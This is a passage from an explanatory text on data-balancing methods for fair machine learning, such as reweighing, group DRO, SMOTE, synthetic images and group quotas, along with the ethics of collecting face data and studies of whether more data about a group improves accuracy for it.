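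| Reweighing | No | Yes |
| Relabelling | No | Yes |
| Discarding or copying records at random within each group | Yes | No |
| Discarding or copying to equalise every combination of group and label | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic examples | Yes | Only if the developer sets a number for each label |
| Maximum entropy method | Yes | Yes |
| Selecting a subset under group quotas | Yes | No |
| Balancing web-scale image-text data | Yes | Yes |

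### Collecting more records

In *stratified sampling*, the developer starts with a list that shows each person's group, decides how many people to include from each group, and draws that many at random. The sample then has exactly the chosen numbers, which a single random draw from the whole list would match only roughly. If the list has too few members of a group, the developer can use *targeted collection*, which means looking for more of them elsewhere, such as at another hospital. Rolf and colleagues recount that after the *Gender Shades* study exposed the errors of commercial face-analysis programs, companies gathered more data on the groups those programs had served badly.

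Someone has to decide how many records each group should supply. If the aim is to estimate a model's overall error as precisely as possible, the answer depends partly on how much the model's errors vary within each group. Let σₐ be the standard deviation of the errors in group *a*. With *n* records in total, the variance of the estimate is

(1/*n*) × [γ₁²σ₁²/α₁ + γ₂²σ₂²/α₂ + …]

This is smallest when each group's allocation is proportional to γₐσₐ. If A is 80% of the population and B is 20%, but errors vary twice as much in B, the best allocation is two-thirds to A and one-third to B. Proportional representation is best by this measure only when errors vary equally in every group. The developer can also train a model, collect more records from the group for which it is least accurate, and repeat.

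Targeted collection often fails because the new records come from somewhere else. Another hospital may treat different illnesses, use different equipment or record outcomes differently, so its records for a group may do little to improve the model's predictions for that group at the first hospital. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, combined intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals and found that raising a group's share this way did not reliably improve predictions for that group. More records do not help with label bias either if the same biased managers keep writing the labels.

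### Weighting groups

A developer who cannot collect more records can change how much each existing record counts. Training normally minimises the average *loss*, a numerical measure of error, over all records. *Importance weighting* multiplies each record's loss by the ratio of its group's prevalence to its group's allocation, γₐ/αₐ. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the average loss in the population.

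But the estimate can be very unstable. Suppose B makes up 20% of the population and only 10 of the 1,000 training records. Each record from B gets a weight of 0.20/0.01, or 20, and each record from A gets 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. One mistake about a member of B moves the estimated error rate by two percentage points, compared with 0.08 for a member of A. The 1,000 records are equivalent to about 215 equally weighted ones, by the formula survey statisticians use for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². If two of the ten people from B are unusual, the model will learn that a fifth of the group is like them.

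Weights can also lose their effect on a large neural network, which may be able to fit every training record perfectly. The loss on each record is then zero, and multiplying it by a weight of 20 still gives zero. In Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, a model trained on reweighted groups did well on a simple artificial task at first but got worse for the worst-off group as training continued, so the developer had to know when to stop.

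*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, sets the weights during training instead of beforehand. It minimises the highest average loss of any group by repeatedly raising the weights of groups with large losses and updating the model using the new weights. Suppose group A supplies 80% of the data and group B the rest, and the average loss is 0.10 in A and 0.30 in B. Suppose also that a change to the model would raise A's loss to 0.15 and lower B's to 0.20. Ordinary training would not make this change, because the overall loss would rise from 0.14 to 0.16, but group DRO would, because the highest group loss would fall from 0.30 to 0.20.

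This can go wrong if B's outcomes are inherently harder to predict than A's. No model will then get B's loss down to A's level, and the procedure may keep making the model worse for A with very little improvement for B. If a group is tiny, the model can instead memorise its few records. The group's training loss then falls to near zero and the procedure stops giving it extra weight, even though the model is still often wrong about new members.

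Researchers often define the groups for this method by label as well as by attribute. One of the data sets that Idrissi and colleagues use is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair. The four groups are blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. Giving more weight to blond men increases men's share of the data and also makes blond hair more common among the men.

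### Reweighing and relabelling

*Reweighing* changes only the group-label association. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each combination of group *a* and label *y* the weight

W(*a*, *y*) = P(*a*) P(*y*) / P(*a*, *y*)

The top of the fraction is the share of the data this combination would have if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is the share it actually has. In the employer's data, 460 of the 1,000 labels are favourable. If group and label were unrelated, 46% of B's 200 records, or 92, would be favourable. Only 60 are, so each of those 60 gets a weight of 92/60.

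| Group and label | Records | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, favourable | 400 | 368 | 0.92 |
| A, unfavourable | 400 | 432 | 1.08 |
| B, favourable | 60 | 92 | 1.53 |
| B, unfavourable | 140 | 108 | 0.77 |

After weighting, both groups have a favourable rate of 46%. B's share is still 20%, because its weights add up to 200. The developer then trains an ordinary model on the weighted records, and the model does not need anyone's group as an input when it is used on new people. IBM's fairness toolkit, AIF360, includes the method.

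Reweighing cannot add information that the 60 favourable records lack. If all 60 people worked in sales, reweighing will only strengthen the model's association between working in sales and being a good employee from B. The weights also grow quickly when a combination is rare. If only three of B's records were favourable, each would get a weight of about 27.

The method also assumes that group and label *should* be unrelated, and whether that is right depends on where the association came from. Kamiran and Calders describe a survey of hospital patients in which the researcher who covers the Eindhoven area diagnoses anxiety more readily than colleagues elsewhere. A model trained on the results would predict anxiety more often for people in Eindhoven. Removing the association between place and diagnosis makes sense in this case because the researcher caused it. If people in Eindhoven really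 were more anxious, reweighing would hide that.

*FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) weights records so that favourable and unfavourable labels are equally common within every group, whereas reweighing gives every group the overall rate of favourable labels. If B's total weight stays at 200, its favourable records get a weight of 1.67 and its unfavourable ones 0.71, while A's records, already half favourable, keep a weight of 1. Yu and colleagues chose this target to bring a model closer to equalised odds. They assume the labels are correct.

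Kamiran and Calders also propose relabelling, which they call *massaging*. It changes the labels and leaves the features alone, the reverse of the feature repair that Feldman and colleagues proposed. If the rates of favourable labels differ by *d*, the number of labels to change in each group is

*M* = *d* × *n*_A × *n*_B / *n*

In the example this is 0.2 × 800 × 200 / 1,000, or 32. To choose which labels to change, the developer trains a model on the original data and ranks everyone by predicted chance of a favourable label. The developer then switches the labels of the 32 highest-scoring people in B who had unfavourable labels and the 32 lowest-scoring people in A who had favourable ones. Both groups again end up with 46% favourable labels, and the changes affect the people the model was least sure about. If the original labels were right, the developer has made 64 of them wrong. If managers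 had underrated members of B, some of the changes will correct mistakes, but the ranking comes from a model trained on the same managers' labels.

### Discarding and copying records

Kamiran and Calders offer a sampling version of reweighing for training procedures that cannot use weights. It draws 368, 432, 92 and 108 records from the four combinations. Uniform sampling gives every record within a combination the same chance of being copied or left out. Preferential sampling starts with borderline cases, so it copies the lowest-scoring favourable records in B and drops the highest-scoring unfavourable ones.

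Undersampling discards records from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. CelebA's training data have 162,770 photographs, but only 1,387 are of blond men, the smallest of the four groups. Equalising the groups leaves 5,548 photographs, or about 3% of the data, and loses most of the information about the other groups, including rare kinds of people within them. Even so, Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying this method first. In their experiments, it did about as well for the worst-off group as other ways of balancing, and a pass through the data took 5 minutes on average, compared with 33 for reweighting and 39 for group DRO.

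Oversampling keeps every record and adds copies of those from the smaller groups. If the developer copies only records with favourable labels, as Hickman and colleagues did, the association between group and label also changes. Tan and colleagues point out that the copies contain no new information and that the model may fit the copied records too closely. A hospital with five cases of a disease in its smallest ethnic group can copy them until it has a hundred records, but it still has data on only five patients. If a developer makes the copies before setting aside test data, some patients will appear in both the training and test data, and the model will seem far better at recognising the disease than it is.

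### Synthetic examples

Developers often try to avoid exact copies by generating new examples. The standard method for tables of numbers is SMOTE, which stands for *synthetic minority over-sampling technique*. It picks a record *x* from the group and label that need more examples, finds a similar record *x*′ with the same group and label, and creates a new one somewhere between them:

new record = *x* + *u*(*x*′ − *x*)

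where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. If one woman has 4 years of experience and a test score of 70, another has 8 years and a score of 90, and *u* is 0.25, the invented woman has 5 years and a score of 75. A related method, ADASYN, creates more examples around people whom a model is likely to misclassify. Neither method can invent a kind of person very different from those already in the data, and the point halfway between two real people may describe nobody. A patient halfway between one who is pregnant and one who is not is an obvious case.

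Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, analyse *full balancing*, which adds synthetic records until every combination of group and label has as many as the largest. In the employer's data, this means adding 340 favourable and 260 unfavourable records for B, so that each of the four combinations has 400. This changes both B's share of the data and the association between group and label. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, full balancing narrows the gap in true positive rates if the synthetic records are close enough to real ones. They also show that with unlimited data and a perfect generator, adding synthetic records is equivalent to weighting the real ones. Any advantage over weighting must therefore come from filling gaps in a small sample or from what the generator has learned from other data.

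In their simulations, SMOTE and ADASYN generally narrowed the gap more than weighting did. But the results became erratic when B had only a few dozen of the 6,000 records, which is when a developer would most want help. Full balancing is not always best, so Ma and colleagues propose a search that starts with no synthetic data. At each step, it tries adding some to, or removing some from, one combination at a time and tests each option on real records held back from training. It keeps the change that most narrows the gap without reducing accuracy by more than a set amount, and stops when no change helps enough.

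For images, developers now use generative models such as Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from written descriptions. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) adapted the model to each group in a data set by training it further on that group's pictures. They generated 5,000 images per group, kept the three-quarters that best matched the description and the group's real pictures, and trained a classifier on equal numbers from each group. They then retrained only the classifier's last layer on the real pictures, so that it would adjust to them without learning their imbalance.

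On CelebA, their best version recognised hair colour correctly for 84% of the worst-off group, compared with 48% for ordinary training and 89% for group DRO. They then skewed the data much further, so that 99.9% of the images followed the stereotype that blond people are women. Group DRO fell to 27%, but the synthetic method still reached 82%. Generated images seem most useful when there are almost no real ones to weight. This differs from what Ma and colleagues found with SMOTE, probably because Stable Diffusion can draw on the many images of blond men in its own training data, while SMOTE uses only the records in the dataset being balanced.

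Generated images have problems of their own. When prompted for a water bird on land, Stable Diffusion often included water, because its own training data also contained the association that the developer wanted to remove. On UTKFace, a set of faces labelled by age and sex, one version produced girls from a narrow range of ages and ethnic backgrounds. When Basu and colleagues skewed that data set severely, many of the generated faces were irrelevant or unlike the real ones, and the adapted generators did worse than the unadapted one. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) describes a similar method, which adds images where a data set has few examples while keeping them close to the originals, and reports that the method outperforms earlier ones.

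The medical evidence is more modest. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) tested classifiers trained on synthetic chest X-rays before real ones. The performance gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 0.051 to 0.038 on one collection of X-rays and from 0.110 to 0.104 on another. The confidence intervals overlap heavily in both cases, so these reductions could be due to chance. The classifiers improved for every demographic group, which may matter more to patients than the gap.

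### The maximum entropy method

Celis and colleagues combine weighting with synthesis. Their method constructs a probability distribution over every possible record and draws a new data set from it:

1. Weight the real records so that the groups have equal total weight and equal rates of favourable labels. Call the result *w*.
2. Mix *w* with the uniform distribution *u*, which gives every possible combination of attributes the same probability: *q* = *Cu* + (1 − *C*)*w*. Celis and colleagues set *C* to 0.5.
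3. Choose a target average for each attribute. One option is to keep the averages in the original data but set the share of women to one-half.
4. Find the distribution *p* that has these averages and is otherwise as close as possible to *q*.
5. Draw as many records from *p* as needed.

"Close" here means a small value of Σ *p*(*x*) log[*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)], a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The solution always has the form

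*p*(*x*) ∝ *q*(*x*) e^(λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂ + …)

with one number λ for each attribute. In the simplest case, where the only task is to raise B's share from 20% to 50%, λ for membership of B is log 4. Every record from B becomes four times as probable relative to the records from A, which turns 20 to 80 into 80 to 80. One number per attribute is also what makes the method practical. The larger version of the COMPAS data that Celis and colleagues used has 19 attributes and about 140 billion possible records, far too many to handle one by one, but the calculation took 40 seconds.

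On the Adult data, the method produced nearly equal numbers of women and men and an income ratio of at least 0.97, which neither kind of weighting could do alone. Its theoretical guarantee was a ratio of only 0.23. The main risk is that some generated records will describe implausible people, because the uniform distribution makes a teenager with a doctorate as likely as a 40-year-old with a high-school diploma. In return, the developer can publish the generated data without releasing anyone's actual record, although that alone does not guarantee privacy.

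### Quotas and web-scale data

Sometimes a developer has more data than it can use. Suppose it has 10,000 photographs and can afford to have 1,000 labelled. Picking the 1,000 with the highest quality scores may leave out most of the photographs of a minority group. With a quota of at least 200 from that group, the developer takes the group's 200 highest-scoring photographs and fills the other 800 places with the highest-scoring photographs that remain. This selection is simple when nobody belongs to two groups, but it becomes very hard to compute when the quotas cover overlapping groups, such as women, Black people and people over sixty.

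A quota controls how many members of a group are selected, but not whether the score ranks them properly. If the score favours bright, high-contrast pictures, all 200 photographs of people with dark skin may come from well-lit studios. Quotas also don't change the labels. In American hiring, they may be illegal.

Web data require a method that can control both shares and labels for a billion examples. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, developed one for CLIP, a kind of model that learns from pictures on the web and their captions. Their algorithm, *Multi-Modal Moment Matching* or M4, gives each example a probability *q* of staying in the data. Let *s* be 1 if the example shows a member of some group and 0 if not, let π be the share that the developer wants for that group, and let *y* be 1 if the example concerns some occupation. The algorithm looks for probabilities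 that satisfy, for every group and occupation,

|E[*q*(*s* − π)]| ≤ ε_R and |E[*q*(*s* − π)*y*]| ≤ ε_D

where E means the average over the data, and ε_R and ε_D are small tolerances. The first condition controls the group's share of all the examples and the second controls its share within each occupation.

For example, a set of 100 pictures of pilots has 90 of men and 10 of women, and the target is one-half. Each picture of a woman that the algorithm keeps adds ½ to the sum in the second condition, and each picture of a man subtracts ½. The sum is zero if the algorithm keeps all ten pictures of women and keeps each picture of a man with a probability of one in nine, which leaves about 20 pictures.

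M4 finds the probabilities by going through the data one example at a time. It keeps a running penalty for each condition, uses the penalties to calculate the current example's *q*, and raises the penalty for any condition that the data so far violate. It also keeps each *q* close to the overall share of data the developer wants to retain, and even closer for examples the developer has marked as valuable. If the conditions cannot all hold at once, the algorithm allows small violations.

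Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could keep 90% of their examples, but the ones they lost were disproportionately pictures of people. Models trained on the balanced data became somewhat better at classifying objects and worse at matching pictures with captions, though better-filtered data and a newer type of model removed this disadvantage. A model might still associate pilots with men through a proxy, because cockpits look like machines and the data link machines with men elsewhere. The researchers therefore also balanced gender against a list of proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase", but the extra conditions conflicted with the original ones, and the association between gender and occupation ended up stronger than with the simpler balancing.

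### Where group labels come from

Nearly all of these methods require a group label for each training record. The most direct way to get one is to ask people how they identify. Self-report is the best evidence of this, but many people decline to answer, as most pymetrics applicants did. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, so balancing their records would not necessarily balance the rest.

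Annotators can instead assign the label from a photograph or a document. This records how a person looks to a stranger, and Idrissi and colleagues note that it is expensive. Having a program infer the label is cheapest. Analysts of American lending, for example, often estimate race from surname and address. With a billion images, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had no realistic alternative to inference, so they inferred perceived gender separately from the picture and the caption and balanced the data against both.

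Errors in the group labels weaken the correction and hide the gap that remains. Suppose a program infers the labels in the employer's data and assigns a random 10% of each group to the wrong group. It then counts 260 people in B, 80 of whom really belong to A. The favourable rate appears to be 36% in B, instead of 30%, and 49.5% in A. Reweighing by these labels gives both recorded groups a rate of 46%. But in the same weighted data, the rate is 48% for people who truly belong to A and 38% for those who truly belong to B. Half of the original 20-point gap remains, and anyone who checks the result with the same inferred labels will find no gap.

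Real errors are rarely random, which can make matters worse. *Gender Shades* found that commercial programs misclassified the sex of dark-skinned women far more often than that of light-skinned men. A developer who used such a program to balance a data set by sex would most often mislabel dark-skinned women, the group already worst served.

Some methods try to do without group labels. *Just Train Twice* trains a simple model briefly, then trains again with the records it got wrong repeated, on the assumption that these mostly belong to people who do not fit the majority pattern. But the developer must still choose among many versions of the model, using held-back records called validation data. Idrissi and colleagues found that when the validation data lacked group labels, accuracy for the worst-off group fell by 10 to 24 percentage points on average, depending on the method, and by about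 20 points for Just Train Twice. A developer who can label only some of the records should therefore probably label the validation data first.

### Consent, surveillance and exploitation

Weighting and copying use records that the developer already has. Collecting new data puts the burden on people from the missing group, and Rolf and colleagues warn that it can expose them to surveillance or bypass their consent. The best-known cases involve face data sets.

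In January 2019 IBM released *Diversity in Faces*, a dataset of about a million annotated photographs meant to help researchers make face recognition work equally well for everyone. The photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where their owners had published them under licences that allowed re-use. In March NBC News reported that people in the photographs had not known about the dataset. The photographer grants a copyright licence, and it does not show whether the person in the picture agreed to have her face measured.

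In October 2019 the New York *Daily News* reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had sought out people with dark skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offered them $5 gift cards. Some contractors said they had been told to describe the scan as a game and to hurry people through the consent form. Google suspended the work after the report. It had wanted its phones to recognise faces of every skin tone, which is exactly what advocates of representative data ask for. The project was exploitative because it deceived people and looked for them where $5 was hard to refuse.

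Two later datasets answer the complaints about deception and pay. For *Casual Conversations* (2021), a collection of videos, Facebook paid about 3,000 people who agreed to take part and stated their own age and gender, which makes the labels more reliable than guesses. Sony's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark* (2025) has about 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from around the world, who consented, were paid and can withdraw. But both datasets are small compared with CelebA, which has 200,000 photographs, and both were made mainly for testing models, which takes far fewer images than training them. If someone withdraws, deleting their photograph also does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

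Synthetic faces may be the least intrusive option for a very rare group, but generating them still raises the question of consent. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures gathered from the web, mostly without the subjects' knowledge, and Basu and colleagues adapted it with photographs of celebrities. The people in those pictures have as much reason to object as the people on Flickr. Honest consent and fair pay also do not address the objection that better data can make a whole group easier to track.

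## Whether more data about a group makes a model more accurate for it

People who argue for proportional training data assume that a model predicts less accurately for a group with few records in that data. This is usually true when the group is almost absent. Above that level, adding records sometimes helps a great deal and sometimes doesn't help at all, and a model trained on equal numbers from each group is often still less accurate for one of them. The size of the gain matters because collecting more records costs money and can expose the group's members to surveillance.

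### Face analysis and chest X-rays

The best-known evidence is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, another common benchmark, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this set. Across the three programs, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

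*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

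The audits show that companies could quickly make their programs much more accurate for a neglected group. They are weaker evidence about the role of training data. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the make-up of public test sets, not of the companies' own training sets. The companies gathered more data afterwards, but the new versions may have included other improvements, and nobody outside the companies could tell how much each change contributed.

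Experiments can test whether more data about a group makes a model more accurate for that group by changing only the training data. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) trained networks on sets of chest X-rays with different shares of men and women. The networks diagnosed disease less well in whichever sex was underrepresented. But Alloula and colleagues cite work by Weng and colleagues (2023) in which accuracy on women's medical images stayed the same, and sometimes fell, as women's share of the training data rose.

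### A formula for a group's error

Rolf and colleagues offer a formula that allows for both kinds of result. If *nₐ* of the *n* training records come from group *a*, the model's error for that group is roughly

errorₐ = σₐ² · *nₐ*^(−*p*) + τₐ² · *n*^(−*q*) + δₐ

- The σ term is error that only the group's own records can reduce. The exponent *p* sets how fast it falls: doubling the group's records halves the term if *p* is 1, but lowers it by only 7% if *p* is 0.1.
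- The τ term is error that anyone's records can reduce, at a speed set by *q*.
- The last term, δ, is error that remains however much data the developer collects, for example because the features do not contain enough information to predict the outcome.

Suppose pay rises with experience at the same rate in two countries but starts from a different base in each. A model can learn the effect of experience from both countries' records, but it can learn each country's base only from that country's own records. Rolf and colleagues analyze a linear model of this kind and find that the group-specific part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*nₐ*, so *p* is 1.

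The formula also gives the best allocation, meaning each group's best share of a training set of fixed size. Take the simplest case, in which only a group's own records matter and σ, δ and *p* are the same for everyone. A group's allocation is αₐ, so *nₐ* = αₐ*n*. Weighting each group's error by its prevalence γₐ, its share of the population, gives an average error of

Σ γₐ [σ² (αₐ*n*)^(−*p*) + δ]

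Since σ, δ and *n* are fixed, the developer only has to minimise Σ γₐαₐ^(−*p*), with the allocations adding up to 1. At the minimum, moving a record from one group to another cannot help, so an extra record must be worth the same in every group:

*p*γₐαₐ^(−(*p*+1)) = λ

where λ is the same number for all groups. Solving for αₐ shows that the best allocation is proportional to γₐ^(1/(1+*p*)). When *p* is 1, this is the square root of prevalence. For groups of 10% and 90%, the square roots are 0.316 and 0.949, so the smaller group should supply 0.316/(0.316 + 0.949), or 25% of the data.

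The table shows what this achieves with 1,000 records when each group's error is 10/*nₐ*.

| Allocation | Records from the smaller and larger groups | Error in the smaller group | Error in the larger group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100 and 900 | 10% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Lowest average error | 250 and 750 | 4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Equal | 500 and 500 | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |

Even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should therefore give the smaller group more than its proportional share. When that group has 100 records, each new one reduces its error enough to outweigh the group's small weight in the average. In this example, equal allocation gives an average error no higher than proportional allocation does, and it cuts the smaller group's error by four-fifths.

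The best allocation stays the same if other groups' records also help, because the τ term depends only on the total number of records. It does change if σ differs between groups, since it is then proportional to (γₐσₐ²)^(1/(1+*p*)). If σ² is four times as large in the smaller group, that group should supply 40% of the data. If it is less than a ninth as large, the group should supply less than 10%. (The earlier formula for stratified sampling, in which proportional allocation could be best, was for measuring the error of an existing model, and σ was a standard deviation there.)

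### What happened in five data sets

Rolf and colleagues then varied the mix of groups in real data: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses, and the Adult census records. They kept the size of each training set fixed, moved one group's share from 0 to 100%, and repeated this ten times.

Overall accuracy fell most when a group was almost absent from the training data. On the skin lesions, for example, it dropped when less than 20% of the images came from patients aged 55 and over. Between the extremes, changing the groups' shares of the data hardly affected overall accuracy, but it could considerably change the accuracy for each group. A developer can therefore often improve results for the worse-off group without lowering average accuracy much. Weighting scarce groups more heavily during training helped most when a group was very scarce, but it helped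 less than a better mix of groups in the training data.

How much a group's own records improved accuracy for that group varied widely. For the photographs of animals and vehicles, a group's accuracy depended almost entirely on its own records. Images of older patients helped a model diagnose younger patients, but images of younger patients did little to help it diagnose older ones. In the census data, the fitted value of *p* for women was 0.018, so doubling the number of women's records would lower the part of their error that depends on that number by about 1%.

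Across all the groups, *p* ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54. At those values, a 10% group should supply between just over 10% and about 19% of the data, so the 25% figure is more an illustration than a target. Rolf and colleagues also caution that quite different values of *p* can fit the same results, and that *p* often differed between groups in the same data set, which the derivation does not allow for.

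The researchers still tried using the formula to plan a data collection. From a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews in each of two book genres, they estimated which allocation would minimize the error for whichever genre the model predicted less accurately. On average, this allocation kept that error lower than proportional or equal allocation did, with no loss of overall accuracy. But when the new training set was eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

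### Equal numbers and unequal accuracy

Other researchers have balanced the groups exactly and still found a gap in accuracy. Face recognition programs, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, are generally less accurate for women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes how Albiero and colleagues tested whether the shortage of women in training data was the cause. They built five training sets, each with 22,499 people and about 1.9 million photographs, that differed only in the share of women.

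The table shows how often the resulting networks matched two photographs of the same person when the threshold was set so that they wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of different people. The test photographs were police-style portraits.

| Women's share of training data | White women | White men | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.9% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| 25% | 96.5% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
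| 50% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| 75% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 90.9% | 98.4% | 94.8% |

Accuracy for each group was lowest when the training data included no one of that group's sex. Most of the improvement came from raising that sex's share of the data from zero to a quarter, which increased accuracy for white men by nearly eight points. With equal numbers of men and women, accuracy was still higher for men, by 1.8 points among white people and 1.3 among Black people.

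Albiero and colleagues also removed photographs of men from a full collection that was two-thirds male, until men and women were equally represented. With their most accurate training method, this slightly lowered accuracy for women, from 99.4% to 99.1% for white women and from 99.7% to 99.6% for Black women. With an older method and a different collection, it raised accuracy for Black women from 70% to 85%. So the same kind of balancing can help or hurt, depending on how the developer trains the network.

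Part of the remaining gap seems to come from hairstyles. The face usually fills 25% to 45% of a woman's portrait and 45% to 70% of a man's, because women's hair more often covers the ears and the sides of the face, and women's faces tend to be smaller. Albiero and colleagues masked all the photographs to the same area and matched women's pictures with men's that showed a similar amount of face. Among both Black and white people, the network then recognised women at least as often as men, even though most of its training photographs were of men. It still mistook two different women for the same person more often than two different men. Adding photographs of women to the training data cannot reveal the part of a face that hair covers in the picture the network has to recognise.

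Differences in difficulty may also explain a result from skin cancer detection. Abbasi-Sureshjani, Raumanns and colleagues (2020), in *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias*, trained a network on images from 886 men and 858 women. They measured its *AUC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC was 0.90 for women and 0.76 for men. It was also lower for people under 60 (0.76) than for older people (0.84), although the younger group supplied 1,087 of the 1,744 training images. The figures come from a single test set of 553 people, but a shortage of training images cannot explain why the network did worse on the larger age group.

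Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues then trained a version designed to remove information about sex from the network's internal features. The gap in AUC between the sexes shrank from 14 points to 5, but AUC fell for both, to 0.78 for women and 0.73 for men.

In Rolf and colleagues' formula, a difficult group may have a large σ and need more records, or it may have a large δ, in which case more records cannot close the gap. Suppose a group's error is 1/√*nₐ* + δ, where δ is 5% in group A and 15% in group B because B's outcomes are noisier. With 10,000 records from A and 100 from B, the errors are 6% and 25%. Increasing B's records to 10,000 lowers its error to 16%, a substantial improvement, but a gap of ten points remains. Only better features or less noisy labels might reduce it.

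### When balanced data widen a gap

Training one model on two groups can produce a larger performance gap between them than training a separate model for each. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, call this *difficulty amplification*. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so they may favour whichever group is simpler for them to learn, even when both groups are the same size and have the same mix of labels.

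Bell and Sagun tested this on FairFace, a collection of faces that annotators labelled by apparent race and age. They took the same number of faces from each racial group, matched the groups by age, and trained a network to guess each person's age band out of nine. The network was less accurate for Black faces than for most other groups. In all but one comparison, the difference in accuracy was worse for Black faces with one network trained on all the groups than with a separate network for each.

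Whether the gap grew or shrank depended on the network. In 30 artificial tasks that combined an easy pair of image categories with a hard pair, a widely used network called ResNet-18 multiplied the gap by 1.19 on average, which would turn a 10-point gap into one of about 12. An older and simpler network, LeNet, multiplied it by 0.84. But LeNet was also less accurate overall and may have narrowed the gap by doing poorly on everything, so this result is not a good reason to use it.

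When Bell and Sagun used about 1.6 times as many Black faces as faces from each other group, the accuracy gap between Black faces and every other group narrowed. Giving each Black face twice the weight also helped, but less. Their experiment suggests that equal numbers of records do not guarantee equal accuracy, and that adding records can help a group that a model serves badly. A developer may not know how many records a group needs until after training a model.

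### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues studied why some groups gain from a larger share of the training data and others do not. For handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments, they trained a model on a random part of the data, then retrained its last layer on 11 sets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They fitted a straight line to the results, and its slope estimates how much accuracy the group gains over that range.

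The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, or from no gain to a gain of 14 percentage points. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether all or none of the retraining data came from them. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when retrained without any images from that source.

None of the usual explanations consistently predicted which groups would gain from more data. Patients with support devices supplied less than a fifth of the original X-rays, for example, but adding more of their X-rays did not improve predictions for them. Groups that the original model was inaccurate for often gained little. An uneven split between favourable and unfavourable labels within a group did not reliably predict a gain either.

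Alloula and colleagues propose an explanation based on how the model represents its inputs. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *latent representation*, and its last layer learns a boundary between, say, the representations that indicate disease and those that do not. If sick men and sick women have similar representations, and healthy men and healthy women do too, a boundary learned from men will also work for women. If the representations differ, the model needs examples of women to learn where their boundary lies. According to this *latent separation hypothesis*, a group's share of the training data matters more when its representations are further from those of other groups with the same label.

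In the handwritten digit experiment, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and half of the digits were red and half green. Colour has no bearing on whether a digit is odd, and a model retrained only on red digits did about as well on green ones. But a model that has seen only low digits has no examples of 7 from which to learn that it is odd. Accuracy on high or low digits dropped sharply when they were missing from the retraining data, and the representations of high and low digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits.

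Alloula and colleagues prove one part of the hypothesis. They measure separation by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between two groups in how often their representations fall in any one region. It is 0 if the groups are distributed identically and 1 if they do not overlap. Let ε be an upper limit on this distance among people with the same label. If two models share the same representations and differ only in last layers trained on different allocations, then

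|change in the group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

A last layer gives the same label to everyone in a region. The share of a group's sick people who fall in that region is within ε of the share of all sick people who do, and the same is true of healthy people. Each model's accuracy for the group is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy. Between two models, the change in the group's accuracy is within 2ε of the change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, the group's accuracy can change by at most five points.

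This reasoning works for *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative cases, which Alloula and colleagues report in their experiments. For ordinary accuracy, it also requires the groups to have the same base rate. Otherwise, adding members of a group with a higher rate of disease makes disease more common in the training data. This can push the model towards diagnosing disease, which may change its ordinary accuracy for a group even if ε is zero.

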